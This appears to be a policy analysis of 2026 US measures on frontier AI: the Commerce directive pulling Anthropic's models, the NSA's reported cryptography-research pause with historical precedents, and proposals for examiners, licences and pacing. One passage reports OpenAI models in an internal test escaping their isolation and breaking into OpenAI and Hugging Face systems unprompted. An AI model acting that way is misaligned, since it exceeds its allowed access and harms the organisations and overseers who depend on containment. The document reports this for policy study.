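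The letter dropped the licence requirement for the listed bodies "and their foreign national employees", and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. A Brazilian engineer at a listed bank could now use Mythos 5, but an equally qualified Brazilian at an unlisted bank could not. Commerce was now judging people by their employer rather than their nationality. This is easier for a developer to check, and it arguably suits the stated concern better, since a bank can vet its staff and watch what they do. The change also makes the first letter look careless. Two weeks before 26 June, the government had thought it necessary to cut Anthropic's foreign employees off from a model that some of them had presumably helped to build, and their nationality had not changed since.

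The exemption covers employees, so it might not reach contractors, visiting researchers or doctoral students who aren't on the payroll. Banks can manage with that limit, but a university on the list might find that half the people in a laboratory still don't have access.

The list also had a broader effect than the rule it modified. An export rule doesn't restrict Americans who work for American organisations, but Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only to organisations the government had approved. A list of exemptions for foreigners therefore became, in practice, a list of who could use the model inside the United States.

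### Objections to the list

John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, an American free-speech group, told Reuters that nobody knew how the government had picked the companies or why it had left out everyone else. He said this put "too much power in the hands of the government". His objection would stand even if every choice were sensible, because an organisation that doesn't know the criteria can't show that it meets them.

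Allied governments objected to their dependence on Washington. Semafor reported that European officials and other allies were frustrated, and that many users outside the United States did not know when they would regain access to the models. Enterprise DNA, a training company, says that at the G7 summit in Évian on 17 June, allies pressed for a system that gave vetted organisations access under agreed security conditions. Nine days later the United States adopted a similar system, but only for American organisations.

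According to Semafor, American officials thought that Anthropic had given Mythos to some foreign partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. If that was true, it was a good reason to cut off the company, but a much weaker reason to cut off a hospital in Canada or a security researcher in Leeds who had been using the public model. In July, after the directive, a British parliamentary committee warned about such losses of access.

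The first letter also covered foreign researchers inside the United States. Giving a German doctoral student in Boston access to the models counted as an export, but giving her American supervisor access did not. If Anthropic had been able to tell them apart, two people working on the same experiment would have had different tools. A laboratory that wanted to use such a model would then have had a reason to ask applicants for their nationality.

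Kate Koren, a former Commerce Department official now at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that the list was a practical interim step, but that the government still had no system for letting companies release new models widely. She argued that the longer it went without one, the more likely China was to catch up.

### The return of Fable 5

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Fable 5 came back for users worldwide on 1 July.

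In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches for dangerous requests and blocks them. Anthropic says that it stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also blocks more innocent requests during ordinary coding. The company made four commitments to the government as well:

- early access for official testers to its most capable models and their safeguards
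- prompt warning of serious bypasses and patterns of misuse
- staff and computing power for joint research
- work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry

Some of this continued work Anthropic was already doing with the government, and much of it resembles what Executive Order 14409 had invited developers to do voluntarily ten days before the directive. But Anthropic negotiated these commitments while its best product was off the market, a few weeks after it had filed to sell shares to the public, so they were voluntary only in a limited sense.

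After Lutnick lifted the controls, Anthropic no longer needed an export licence, but it wrote that it was still coordinating with the government to expand access to Mythos 5 for its other American and foreign partners.

### Ninety minutes' notice

The best defence of the directive is that emergencies need fast orders. If a bypass did give foreign spies a powerful hacking tool, they could use it throughout a month of public consultation. In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a statutory process that is open, fair and based on technical evidence. It also warned that if a narrow bypass were enough to justify recalling a model, no frontier developer could release anything, because no developer can make a model impossible to bypass.

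American courts already have a way to combine speed with fairness. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but it expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it for good reason or the other side agrees to an extension. Lutnick's order had no end date. He relaxed it after 14 days, but nothing in the letter obliged him to.

Anthropic said that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a possible bypass, and that it had to work out for itself which report had led to the order. On 18 June four members of Congress, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions. Their letter, the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026), asked for information that any developer would need to avoid the same treatment, including whether Commerce had tested rival models against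 the same standard, whether it had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem voluntarily, what would persuade it to restore access, and who would decide.

The government's thin reasons also invited suspicion about its motives. In March the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military use of the company's models, so some people were bound to see the directive as another punishment. The treatment of OpenAI is evidence against this, since OpenAI had no such dispute and still limited GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. But the government had sent OpenAI a request rather than an order like the one it gave Anthropic. If its motives were good, explaining the difference in writing would have helped its case.

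An appeal was unlikely to help. The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the ordinary procedure for challenging a federal agency in court. A company can still bring a constitutional claim, but unless a judge stepped in quickly, the case would probably have outlasted the ban. Negotiation worked instead. Wingrove and Metz reported that Tom Brown, one of Anthropic's founders, met Lutnick and other senior officials. A hospital or university that wanted to be on the list could not expect the same access as a company worth more than $900 billion, and the 26 June letter included no way to apply.

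Even organisations on the list could lose access, because Lutnick reserved the right to change it "at any time". A water company could start checking its control systems with Mythos 5 and lose the model the next day, with the flaws found and the repairs half done. A statute could keep the power to act within 90 minutes but require written reasons within days, an expiry date and a hearing. These rights would help the water company only if they applied to the model's users as well as its developer.

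## Cryptography research: the NSA's requests to AI companies and their precedents

The June directive controlled who could use two finished models. In late 2026, according to several news organisations, the US government asked AI companies to stop research that uses AI to look for weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics used to keep messages secret and prove who sent them. The request reportedly came from the NSA, which protects the American government's communications and breaks other countries' codes.

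### A discovery that helps both sides

RSA, one of the most widely used encryption methods, shows the problem. Its user picks two large prime numbers, keeps them secret and publishes their product. Anyone can encrypt a message with the product, but decrypting it takes a key that the user calculates from the primes. A computer can multiply the primes in an instant, but as far as the public knows, recovering them from a 617-digit product would take longer than anyone can wait. Nobody has proved that there is no shortcut, so people trust RSA because mathematicians have spent decades looking for one without success.

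The same research that could break RSA therefore also gives people reason to trust it. A mathematician who publishes a shortcut for breaking RSA warns every user but also gives every attacker the method. Publishing a software flaw does the same, but a software company can quietly write a patch and send it out within days. A weakness in the mathematics can't be patched, so everyone who relies on RSA has to replace it, which takes years. The replacement doesn't protect messages that a spy agency has already recorded.

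She doesn't have to publish everything. She could, for example, announce the two prime factors of a well-known number, which would prove that she had a method without revealing it. But her rivals would then know that a shortcut exists, and they would search much harder for it.

### What the companies and the NSA have said publicly

Anthropic and OpenAI wrote in a joint statement published on 5 December that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). Both companies had been testing unreleased models. They reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted officials about "what to disclose and when". They also restricted access to the findings, and they will not publish their methods or say exactly when they found the weaknesses. The statement describes no immediate threat to the public and doesn't mention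 a pause in research.

Three days earlier, the NSA (2026) had told the owners of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods meant to resist quantum computers. According to the joint statement, the new standards rest on different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their systems in the first half of 2027, several years sooner than they had planned.

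The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) points out that two official texts of 2 December differ in tone. The NSA's notice called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", while a joint statement by three federal bodies, including the NSA, found no immediate and widespread threat. Both could be right, because the NSA was writing to people who guard information that may have to stay secret for decades. For them, a weakness that an enemy can exploit in five years is already serious.

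On 8 December, the NSA responded to the reports of a pause. In The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms to defend against* (2026), the agency said it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", and was helping companies protect their technology and staff from foreign spies. But DiMolfetta (2026) noted in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* that the agency did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research. Its statement could therefore be true even if it had asked them to slow cryptography research but not other AI work.

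### What unnamed sources say

Reports of the request rely on anonymous sources. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, summarises the New York Times' account, in which the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to halt their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency. Faisal also relays a report by The Information that Mark Chen, who leads research at OpenAI, told his staff in mid-November not to use the company's models on mathematics that might defeat encryption, and warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet".

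Reuters' two sources went further. According to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), which carried the story, they said that Google had also paused, in November, and one of them said that Anthropic had been waiting since October. They described three rules that the NSA was considering:

- people in the AI industry would need US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work
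- the NSA would get a first look at any significant code-breaking result
- companies would limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms

Reuters could not establish whether the NSA's requests would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. The companies are already doing something like the third request. In a joint statement, they promised stronger safeguards, in both their commercial and internal models, against models helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Academic cryptographers attack ciphers as part of their job, so these safeguards will probably block some of their ordinary work, and neither company has announced a way for them to apply for an exception.

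*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), an Axios article, also reports a request to pause, made because intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work. According to the article, the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Faisal reports that the Financial Times' sources said the findings did not compromise RSA-2048, the version of RSA that protects most websites and online banking.

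The request probably happened, since three newsrooms reported it, although they may have shared some sources. It is less certain how far the companies complied. Reuters' sources said that all three had paused, but VandeHei found it unclear whether they had. Anthropic published four cryptography papers on 30 November, during its reported pause. The papers concern lattice problems, which underlie the main post-quantum standards, and the joint statement says the papers are unrelated to the secret weaknesses. Anthropic may have finished them before October, or the pause may have covered only the older methods that most of the internet still uses.

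A clearance rule would also limit who could do the research. The United States normally gives clearances only to its own citizens, but its AI companies employ cryptographers from all over the world. One of Reuters' sources said that some foreign researchers might have their own work classified and lose the right to read it. The June directive briefly had a similar effect on Anthropic's foreign staff.

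### Models held back in secret

VandeHei also claims, more broadly, that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them, "like a secret regulatory regime", and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He names neither a source nor the models. "Rejected" could mean that officials forbade a release, or that they advised against it and the developer agreed. He calls the government's approach "smart, proactive thinking".

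Some public evidence fits his account. In August, Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) quoted the agency's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, as saying "We want access to all the models". Kosiba did not say which companies were taking part in the government's voluntary testing programme. Executive Order 14409 creates no power to refuse a release, so the government would need either the developer's consent or some other authority to stop one, such as the export controls the Commerce Department used in June. The possibility that the government could use such controls again gives developers a strong reason to consent.

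A developer might not learn why its model failed. In a letter, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) notes that the order lets the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. The office also argues that open findings about models benefit later research.

Some oversight is still possible, because Congress's intelligence committees can demand classified briefings and the NSA has an inspector general. These checks work best when somebody complains. The developer knows most about a delay, but it may be reluctant to complain because it needs the agency's goodwill for its next model. Customers, rivals and university laboratories may never learn of the decision.

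The NSA could keep its tests secret and still publish how often it uses them. A secret US court approves surveillance for foreign intelligence, and the federal courts' administrators publish how many applications it grants, changes and refuses each year. A similar count of models reviewed and delayed, with the length of each delay, would show whether "occasionally" means two models or twenty, and attackers would learn almost nothing from it. The NSA could also give the developer written reasons for a delay, which the developer could take to someone outside the agency who holds a clearance.

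The NSA's two jobs make an outside check more important. If the agency is first to see a new way to break a cipher, its code-breakers benefit from keeping the method secret while foreign governments still use the cipher, but everyone else who uses it benefits from a warning. In 2017 the White House published rules under which several agencies together decide whether to tell a software maker about a flaw the government has found. None of the press accounts describes a similar procedure for weaknesses in mathematics. The agency did warn the public in December, sooner than even the companies expected, according to VandeHei.

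### The dispute of the 1970s

The NSA has worked quietly with a company on cryptography before. In the 1970s IBM designed a cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the official American method for protecting unclassified data. In 1974 IBM's team discovered a powerful general attack on ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis, and built DES to resist it. After talking to the NSA, IBM kept the attack secret. The Israeli researchers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered and published it around 1990.

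The secret therefore lasted about sixteen years, and DES was safer against this attack throughout. Meanwhile, designers who didn't know about the attack kept making ciphers that were vulnerable to it, including the Japanese company NTT's FEAL. But the NSA also persuaded IBM to accept a shorter key for DES than many outside critics wanted, which made the cipher easier to break by trying every key. In 1998 a purpose-built machine broke DES this way in less than three days.

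Academics were harder for the NSA to manage. Since 1954 American law had treated cryptography as a munition, so exporting it required the government's permission. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate secretly without first exchanging a key. RSA, a practical system based on the idea, soon followed. In 1977 an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned a professional society that publishing such work could break the export rules. At a conference that autumn, Hellman presented two students' papers himself, on the advice of a university lawyer, because Stanford could more easily defend a professor than a student.

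The next year the government put a secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee, but withdrew the order after protests. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then asked for a dialogue. A group of academics met with the agency's general counsel, and in 1981 the group proposed that authors voluntarily send their papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes, which authors could refuse. Davida, who belonged to the group, dissented.

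Many researchers took part, and the NSA objected to few papers. This counts in the scheme's favour, but it also suggests that the scheme kept little secret. The scheme also could not stop someone determined to leak a paper. In 1989 Xerox decided not to publish an encryption paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle after the NSA objected, but John Gilmore, a programmer who had obtained a copy, posted it on the internet. By then, people were doing good cryptography in many countries where authors had no reason to consult the NSA.

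The reported arrangement of 2026 resembles the DES collaboration more than the review of academic papers. Only a few companies have the models, which they keep on their own servers, so the NSA has fewer people to persuade than it did in 1981. That advantage will shrink as other developers catch up.

### Bernstein and code as speech

The export rules were still in force in the 1990s, when Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. He wanted to publish a paper about it together with the source code, but the State Department told him he needed a licence as an arms exporter. Bernstein sued, arguing that the rule was a prior restraint, a restriction that stops speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints.

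A federal district court agreed in 1996 that source code is speech, and a panel of the Ninth Circuit, an appeals court, upheld the result in 1999 by two votes to one. The majority objected that the licensing rules set no firm deadline for a decision and gave applicants no prompt review by a court. But *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of how US law would treat limits on AI, explains that the appeals court did not extend the protection to object code, the version that instructs a machine. The court later withdrew the ruling so that more of its judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed most of the rules in January 2000, before they did.

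Bernstein's case is therefore not a binding precedent, and the Supreme Court has never settled the question. A second appeals court found in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that source code is protected speech, but it did not decide whether the export rules were lawful. In practice, though, researchers could publish and teach cryptography with little fear of prosecution, and companies could sell strong encryption abroad. Lawsuits were only part of the reason, since online commerce needed strong encryption and foreign firms were ready to sell it.

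### Secret from the moment it exists

Nuclear physics is the main example of stricter control, which the physicists themselves began. Mark and Scher recount that Leo Szilard and his colleagues withheld papers from 1940 onwards for fear of helping Nazi Germany. One of the withheld papers reported how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons, which showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and gave up on graphite. They turned to heavy water and never had enough of it. Withholding the paper worked about as well as secrecy can, but only because the German scientists made that error.

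The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made atomic secrecy permanent. It defined information about the design and manufacture of atomic weapons as "Restricted Data", whether it came from a government laboratory or a private citizen. Such information is "born secret", meaning that no official has to classify it, so people can break the law by passing on something they worked out themselves.

The government has rarely prosecuted anyone under the born-secret rule. In 1979 it tried to stop *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland had written the article from public sources and interviews. A judge blocked it for about six months, until a newspaper printed a letter with similar information and the government dropped the case. The Act is still in force, and no higher court has ruled on whether the rule is constitutional when the government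 applies it to an ordinary citizen.

Mark and Scher note that nine states have nuclear weapons and that nobody has publicly reported a terrorist group with one. The Act may have helped limit their spread, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb only three years after Congress passed it. Physical obstacles probably mattered more. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either takes large plants that inspectors can look for. Someone who steals a mathematical shortcut needs only a computer to use it. If VandeHei is right that breaking encryption would still take a great deal of computing power, controlling chips might partly serve the purpose that controlling uranium does, but only until somebody finds a version of the attack that needs less computing power.

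### Whether US law could restrict AI research

Mark and Scher think a law classifying AI research, modeled on the Atomic Energy Act, would be good policy. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a treaty against some AI research. This makes their doubts about whether the courts would accept such a law more persuasive.

Their argument starts from the First Amendment, which protects academic research and probably commercial research too, though perhaps less strongly. If the government classified a researcher's findings and forbade her to release them, courts would treat this as a classic prior restraint and presume it unconstitutional. The government would then have to show a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat to public safety.

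Cryptography research might pass this test more easily than most AI research. A working attack on the cipher that protects online banking would do direct harm within days of publication, and the publication could not be undone. But the government's lawyers would have difficulty making the case for the December weaknesses, because three federal bodies have already declared that the threat is not immediate and widespread. The lawyers would have to argue that publishing the full method would make it immediate.

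A rule about models would be more likely to survive a court challenge than a rule about findings. Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment to protect the algorithms behind a model but not its weights, which are closer to the object code in Bernstein's case. They think courts would probably allow a system requiring approval before release, as long as it had proper procedures. Such a system would also need a new law, because the Supreme Court's "major questions" doctrine requires clear permission from Congress before an agency takes on a power of great economic or political importance. On that reasoning, the NSA could not make the rules Reuters describes binding on its own.

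The NSA also couldn't simply classify the companies' discoveries. Under the executive order that has governed classification since 2009, officials may classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, or that someone produces for it. Mathematics that Anthropic's staff work out on Anthropic's computers doesn't obviously qualify, though it might if the same staff worked under a government contract, in a small team that coordinates with the NSA. People who receive clearances also sign agreements to keep secrets and submit their writing for review, and in 1980 the Supreme Court enforced such an agreement against a former CIA officer.

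The government therefore avoids most of its legal problems if a company agrees to pause. The company has nothing to sue over, so no court decides whether the threat was direct or immediate. An employee who wants to publish can't easily challenge the pause either, because the First Amendment limits the government, not her employer. She might argue that the company acted under government pressure, but she would need evidence of a request that nobody has officially confirmed.

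### Goldwasser's argument and the replies to it

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on cryptography, responded to the December news in *Fortune*. She argued for careful disclosure but against slowing research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her in their joint statement, adding that people come to trust cryptographic systems that survive repeated attempts to break them. The statement reads like a polite complaint about what the two companies had reportedly agreed to.

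Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, made a similar point to Reuters more bluntly: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." He expects foreign AI companies to do the research that American ones may not. One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that by some estimates Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. If both figures are right, the pause has used up about two-thirds of the lead. The comparison is rough, since a lead in general ability may not be a lead in code-breaking.

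OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly defended government control. He said on a podcast that encryption is a special case because the government has such a strong interest in it, and that officials were right to decide "who sees what when". This explains why the decision might belong to the government, but not why a pause is the right decision. OpenAI itself had just endorsed Goldwasser's view that slowing research won't stop adversaries.

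A better reply is that timing still matters even though others will eventually find the weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI need until the first half of 2027 to replace their own cryptography, and a hospital or a small bank will need longer. More organizations will finish with each month that passes before a hostile government has a working attack. Defenders already know they have to replace the old methods, so a more efficient attack on those methods would add little warning. It would mostly give thieves something more valuable to steal, and Chinese spies would look first in American laboratories.

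That reply supports a pause on turning known weaknesses into practical attacks, but not on all cryptography research, because somebody has to test the new methods before the internet depends on them. Anthropic's lattice papers are an example of such testing. If a similar model could find a serious flaw in the post-quantum standards, hospitals and banks would want to know in 2027, before they had spent years installing them. The reported rules would also require a security clearance for that work if the NSA considered it sensitive, and many of the people best able to do it are not American.

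The careful disclosure Goldwasser prefers can also be combined with secrecy. In the 1980s she helped invent the zero-knowledge proof, a procedure that convinces someone a claim is true without revealing anything else. A company could use one to show outside cryptographers that it can break a particular cipher while keeping the method secret. The joint statement doesn't name the affected algorithms, so for now people outside the companies and the government have to trust their account of how serious the weaknesses are.

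## Licences and resident examiners for AI developers

In 2026 the US government influenced AI companies mostly through requests, and in June through export rules that Congress had written for other purposes. Several proposals would give it powers designed for frontier AI. Some would require developers to get a licence before training or releasing certain models. Others would place resident examiners at each leading developer. These independent inspectors would work inside the company while it builds its models. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a November 2026 policy document that names no author, relies on examiners rather than a licence.

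### A hazard scale, examiners and penalties

The framework starts from the complaint that AI companies decide for themselves which models are dangerous and how much protection is enough. The complaint is largely accurate. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The companies set their own capability thresholds, the points at which a model's abilities would pose a severe risk and call for new precautions. Two companies could therefore judge the same model differently, and either could rewrite its policy.

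Under the framework, federal agencies would instead publish a common hazard scale within six months. The national standards institute, the Energy Department's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would write it together. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and each level would require a set of safeguards.

The idea comes from two existing scales. The Energy Department sorts its nuclear facilities into hazard categories, mostly by how much radioactive material they hold and how far the harm from an accident could reach. Biosafety levels run from 1, for microbes that rarely make healthy adults ill, to 4, for agents such as the Ebola virus. A biologist usually knows which level she needs before she starts, because somebody has already studied the microbe. But AI developers learn what a model can do only by testing it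 during and after training, and a test can miss an ability that users later find. Nobody has a way to measure how well a model could plan an attack that is comparable to weighing plutonium. The framework would check the levels against real incidents, which helps only with dangers that have already appeared.

A team of federal examiners would work inside each company that develops the most advanced models, with full access to its facilities and models. They would test whether the safeguards match each model's hazard level and protect it from theft and misuse. They would not oversee content moderation or business decisions. Large banks and nuclear power plants already have inspectors like this. Those at nuclear plants walk the site, read the logs and sit in on meetings, so they can notice problems that managers have not reported.

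An incident at OpenAI in 2026 shows why it may help to have an examiner on site before a model's release. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that the company's models, running with reduced safeguards during an internal cybersecurity test, got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems. They also broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though nobody had told them to attack it. A rule that applied only at release would not have covered this test. A resident examiner could have asked beforehand how good the isolation was, although OpenAI's own staff presumably asked too.

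The penalties apply more narrowly than the rest of the framework. Its introduction promises consequences for companies that hide known risks, but the detailed provisions cover only AI for high-risk military and intelligence missions. Defence contractors would have to document risks, submit to independent tests before deployment, and disclose known dangers and serious incidents. A company that knowingly hid a serious risk, recklessly ignored warning signs or misrepresented its system could face civil liability and penalties for the resulting harm.

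The framework also objects that legal protections for makers of military equipment can shield AI companies when their models fail. This probably refers to the government contractor defence, which the Supreme Court set out in 1988. A contractor can escape liability for a flawed design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of any dangers that only the contractor knew about. So a company that hides a known danger already loses this defence. The new penalties would make the most difference when a company didn't know of a danger because it had ignored the signs.

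### How this differs from a licence

A licence requires a developer to wait for permission, while the framework lets it train and release a model without asking, as long as its safeguards fit the hazard level. The difference matters most when officials are slow or too few, because a licence keeps an unreviewed model off the market and the framework does not.

Licensing became a prominent idea in 2023. In May, Sam Altman told a Senate committee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke the licence. Two months later, Anderljung and colleagues made a more detailed proposal, which combined a process for setting safety standards, registration and reporting so that a regulator could see what developers were doing, and enforcement, which could mean penalties or a licence. They thought a licence suitable only for the most dangerous work, where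 weaker rules looked inadequate, and warned that such measures might be excessive for the models of the time.

California, New York and Illinois have passed lighter laws based on transparency, written safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In Congress, Senator Adam Schiff of California announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

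Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare MONITOR with two bills in the House of Representatives, the SAFE AI Act and a revised FRONTIER Act, and consider SAFE the strongest. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. SAFE would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal deployment and before release, so it resembles the November framework with an added power to block models. MONITOR would leave the testing to independent verification organisations, although in September Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, had called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions.

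Two Democrats and a Republican proposed SAFE, which would impose civil penalties for violations and let the commerce secretary stop a model that poses "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The emergency power would start almost at once, but most of the bill would not take effect for 18 months, while Anthropic went from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.2 in seven. During those 18 months, the secretary could halt a model but might have no evaluators inside the company to advise him when to do so.

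### What the developers proposed

Anthropic has its own draft bill, which Politico obtained in October. A company spokesperson said it represents the proposals in the Advanced AI Framework, which Anthropic has promoted to lawmakers since June. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess each laboratory and its models. The laboratory could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the results.

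The draft would also override some state AI laws, while none of the three bills in Congress would override stronger state laws. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects how California applies its law to affect AI governance elsewhere in the US and abroad, so a federal override could have effects beyond California.

OpenAI's proposals seem closer to a licence. In September it asked Congress for mandatory national rules based on what models can do (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). The rules would include testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and "pre-deployment evaluation gates". Such a gate is a licence if an official decides whether a model passes, but little more than a checklist if the company decides. OpenAI also wants stronger public institutions that can evaluate models before deployment, which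 would give government staff a larger role than Anthropic's proposal for registered evaluators. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), published in December, is plainer in that it would make government testing mandatory before the release of the most advanced models. It also raises the question of whether some capabilities should be off limits altogether.

| Proposal | Who tests the models | When the government can stop one |
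|---|---|---|
| November framework | Federal examiners inside the company | No explicit power |
| SAFE | Government evaluators inside the company | If the commerce secretary finds it unacceptably dangerous |
| MONITOR | Independent verification organisations | No release without approval |
| FRONTIER | Independent verification organisations | If it is dangerous, but with no binding federal safety standards |
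| Anthropic's draft | Registered evaluators, whom the company may pay | Only for an imminent risk above $1 billion or 50 casualties |

These proposals also differ in whether they regulate a model or the company that makes it. In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for regulating companies, chiefly those that spend very large sums on AI research. They argued that the computation used to train a model is a poor guide to its danger, partly because developers can improve the model a great deal afterwards. Many risks come from how a company behaves, such as how it guards its weights or uses its models internally. This is a reason to prefer resident examiners, who can watch all of this, over a licence for each release. The argument is weaker for a small company that builds a dangerous model cheaply.

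### The employees' letter and proposals to slow development

Testing and safeguards may not be enough if AI improves faster than anyone can test it. In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, Pacing the Frontier, asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the ability to slow down but did not ask for an immediate halt.

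A week later the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, suggested how the United States could begin alone. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, describe four options, which they call tentative:

- a temporary pause on improving frontier models, enforced for example by making companies spend all their computing power on serving customers
- minimum shares of computing power, perhaps 70% for customers and 25% for safety research that the company publishes
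- a rule that companies may automate AI research only with models that finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months
- a limit on the total risk a company may create, which outside assessors would estimate

Under the minimum shares, a company with a million chips would use at least 700,000 to serve customers and 250,000 for published safety work, leaving at most 50,000 for everything else, including training new models. Auditors would check that the company had published the code and results of its safety work, so they wouldn't have to decide whether a particular experiment was really about safety. Having to publish also gives the company a reason not to hide capability research in the safety budget. But 50,000 chips is still a lot, and better methods could let a company make progress with fewer. Lifland and colleagues would therefore have the government measure capabilities and adjust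 the shares.

Lifland and colleagues think the risk limit would be the best system if officials ran it well, because companies could move faster when they could show that doing so was safe. Their example limit is 1% existential risk per month. A company that stayed at that limit for a year would run about an 11% chance of causing a catastrophe, which does not seem cautious. Nobody can measure such a risk to the nearest percentage point, and Lifland and colleagues concede that subjective estimates leave more room for government malice or incompetence.

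Restricting American developers might let China catch up. Lifland and colleagues respond that Chinese companies learn from American models and could steal American methods, so slower progress at the American frontier would slow China too. This is plausible for companies that follow closely behind, but less reassuring about Chinese laboratories' own research. Lifland and colleagues want international rules to replace domestic ones as early as possible.

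### When a model reaches a higher level

Suppose the hazard scale has four levels, and a developer is two months into training a model it expected to stay at level 2. A test then shows that the model can guide someone with no laboratory experience through most of the steps of making a dangerous virus, which puts it at level 3.

Under the November framework, the resident examiners would probably learn of the test result quickly, because they have full access to the company's models and run their own tests. The framework imposes no general duty to report such a result, but a defence contractor would have to disclose the risk to the government. Under Anthropic's draft, the evaluators would have 72 hours after completing an assessment to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent danger. Assessments are periodic, though, so if the last one ended a week before the test, the evaluators might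 not learn of the result for months.

The company now has to meet the level 3 requirements. These might include training the model to refuse questions about viruses, letting fewer employees use it, and guarding the weights against foreign spies. It could improve the refusals in weeks, but better security might take much longer. The framework doesn't settle whether training may continue in the meantime. A developer can save the weights and stop, just as a biologist who finds a more dangerous microbe in her sample can freeze it until she has a suitable laboratory. But if the developer has 100,000 chips that cost $2 an hour each, the delay costs $4.8 million a day unless it finds other work for the chips.

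In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, OpenAI argues that any run of frontier reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards good answers, should stop by default unless the developer produces structured safety documents. Ideally these would become safety cases, the detailed arguments about risk that the aviation and nuclear industries use. OpenAI treats this as a goal and admits that AI developers would have trouble matching those industries' rigour.

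If the developer wants to carry on, the examiners can object, but the framework gives them no explicit power to stop it. SAFE would let the commerce secretary issue an emergency order. MONITOR's licence would let officials refuse the release, but that may be months away. Under Anthropic's draft, the developer's lawyers could argue that an unfinished model on its own servers poses no imminent threat. Any order also works only if the developer is able to carry it out. The AI Kill Switch Act, announced in July, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026).

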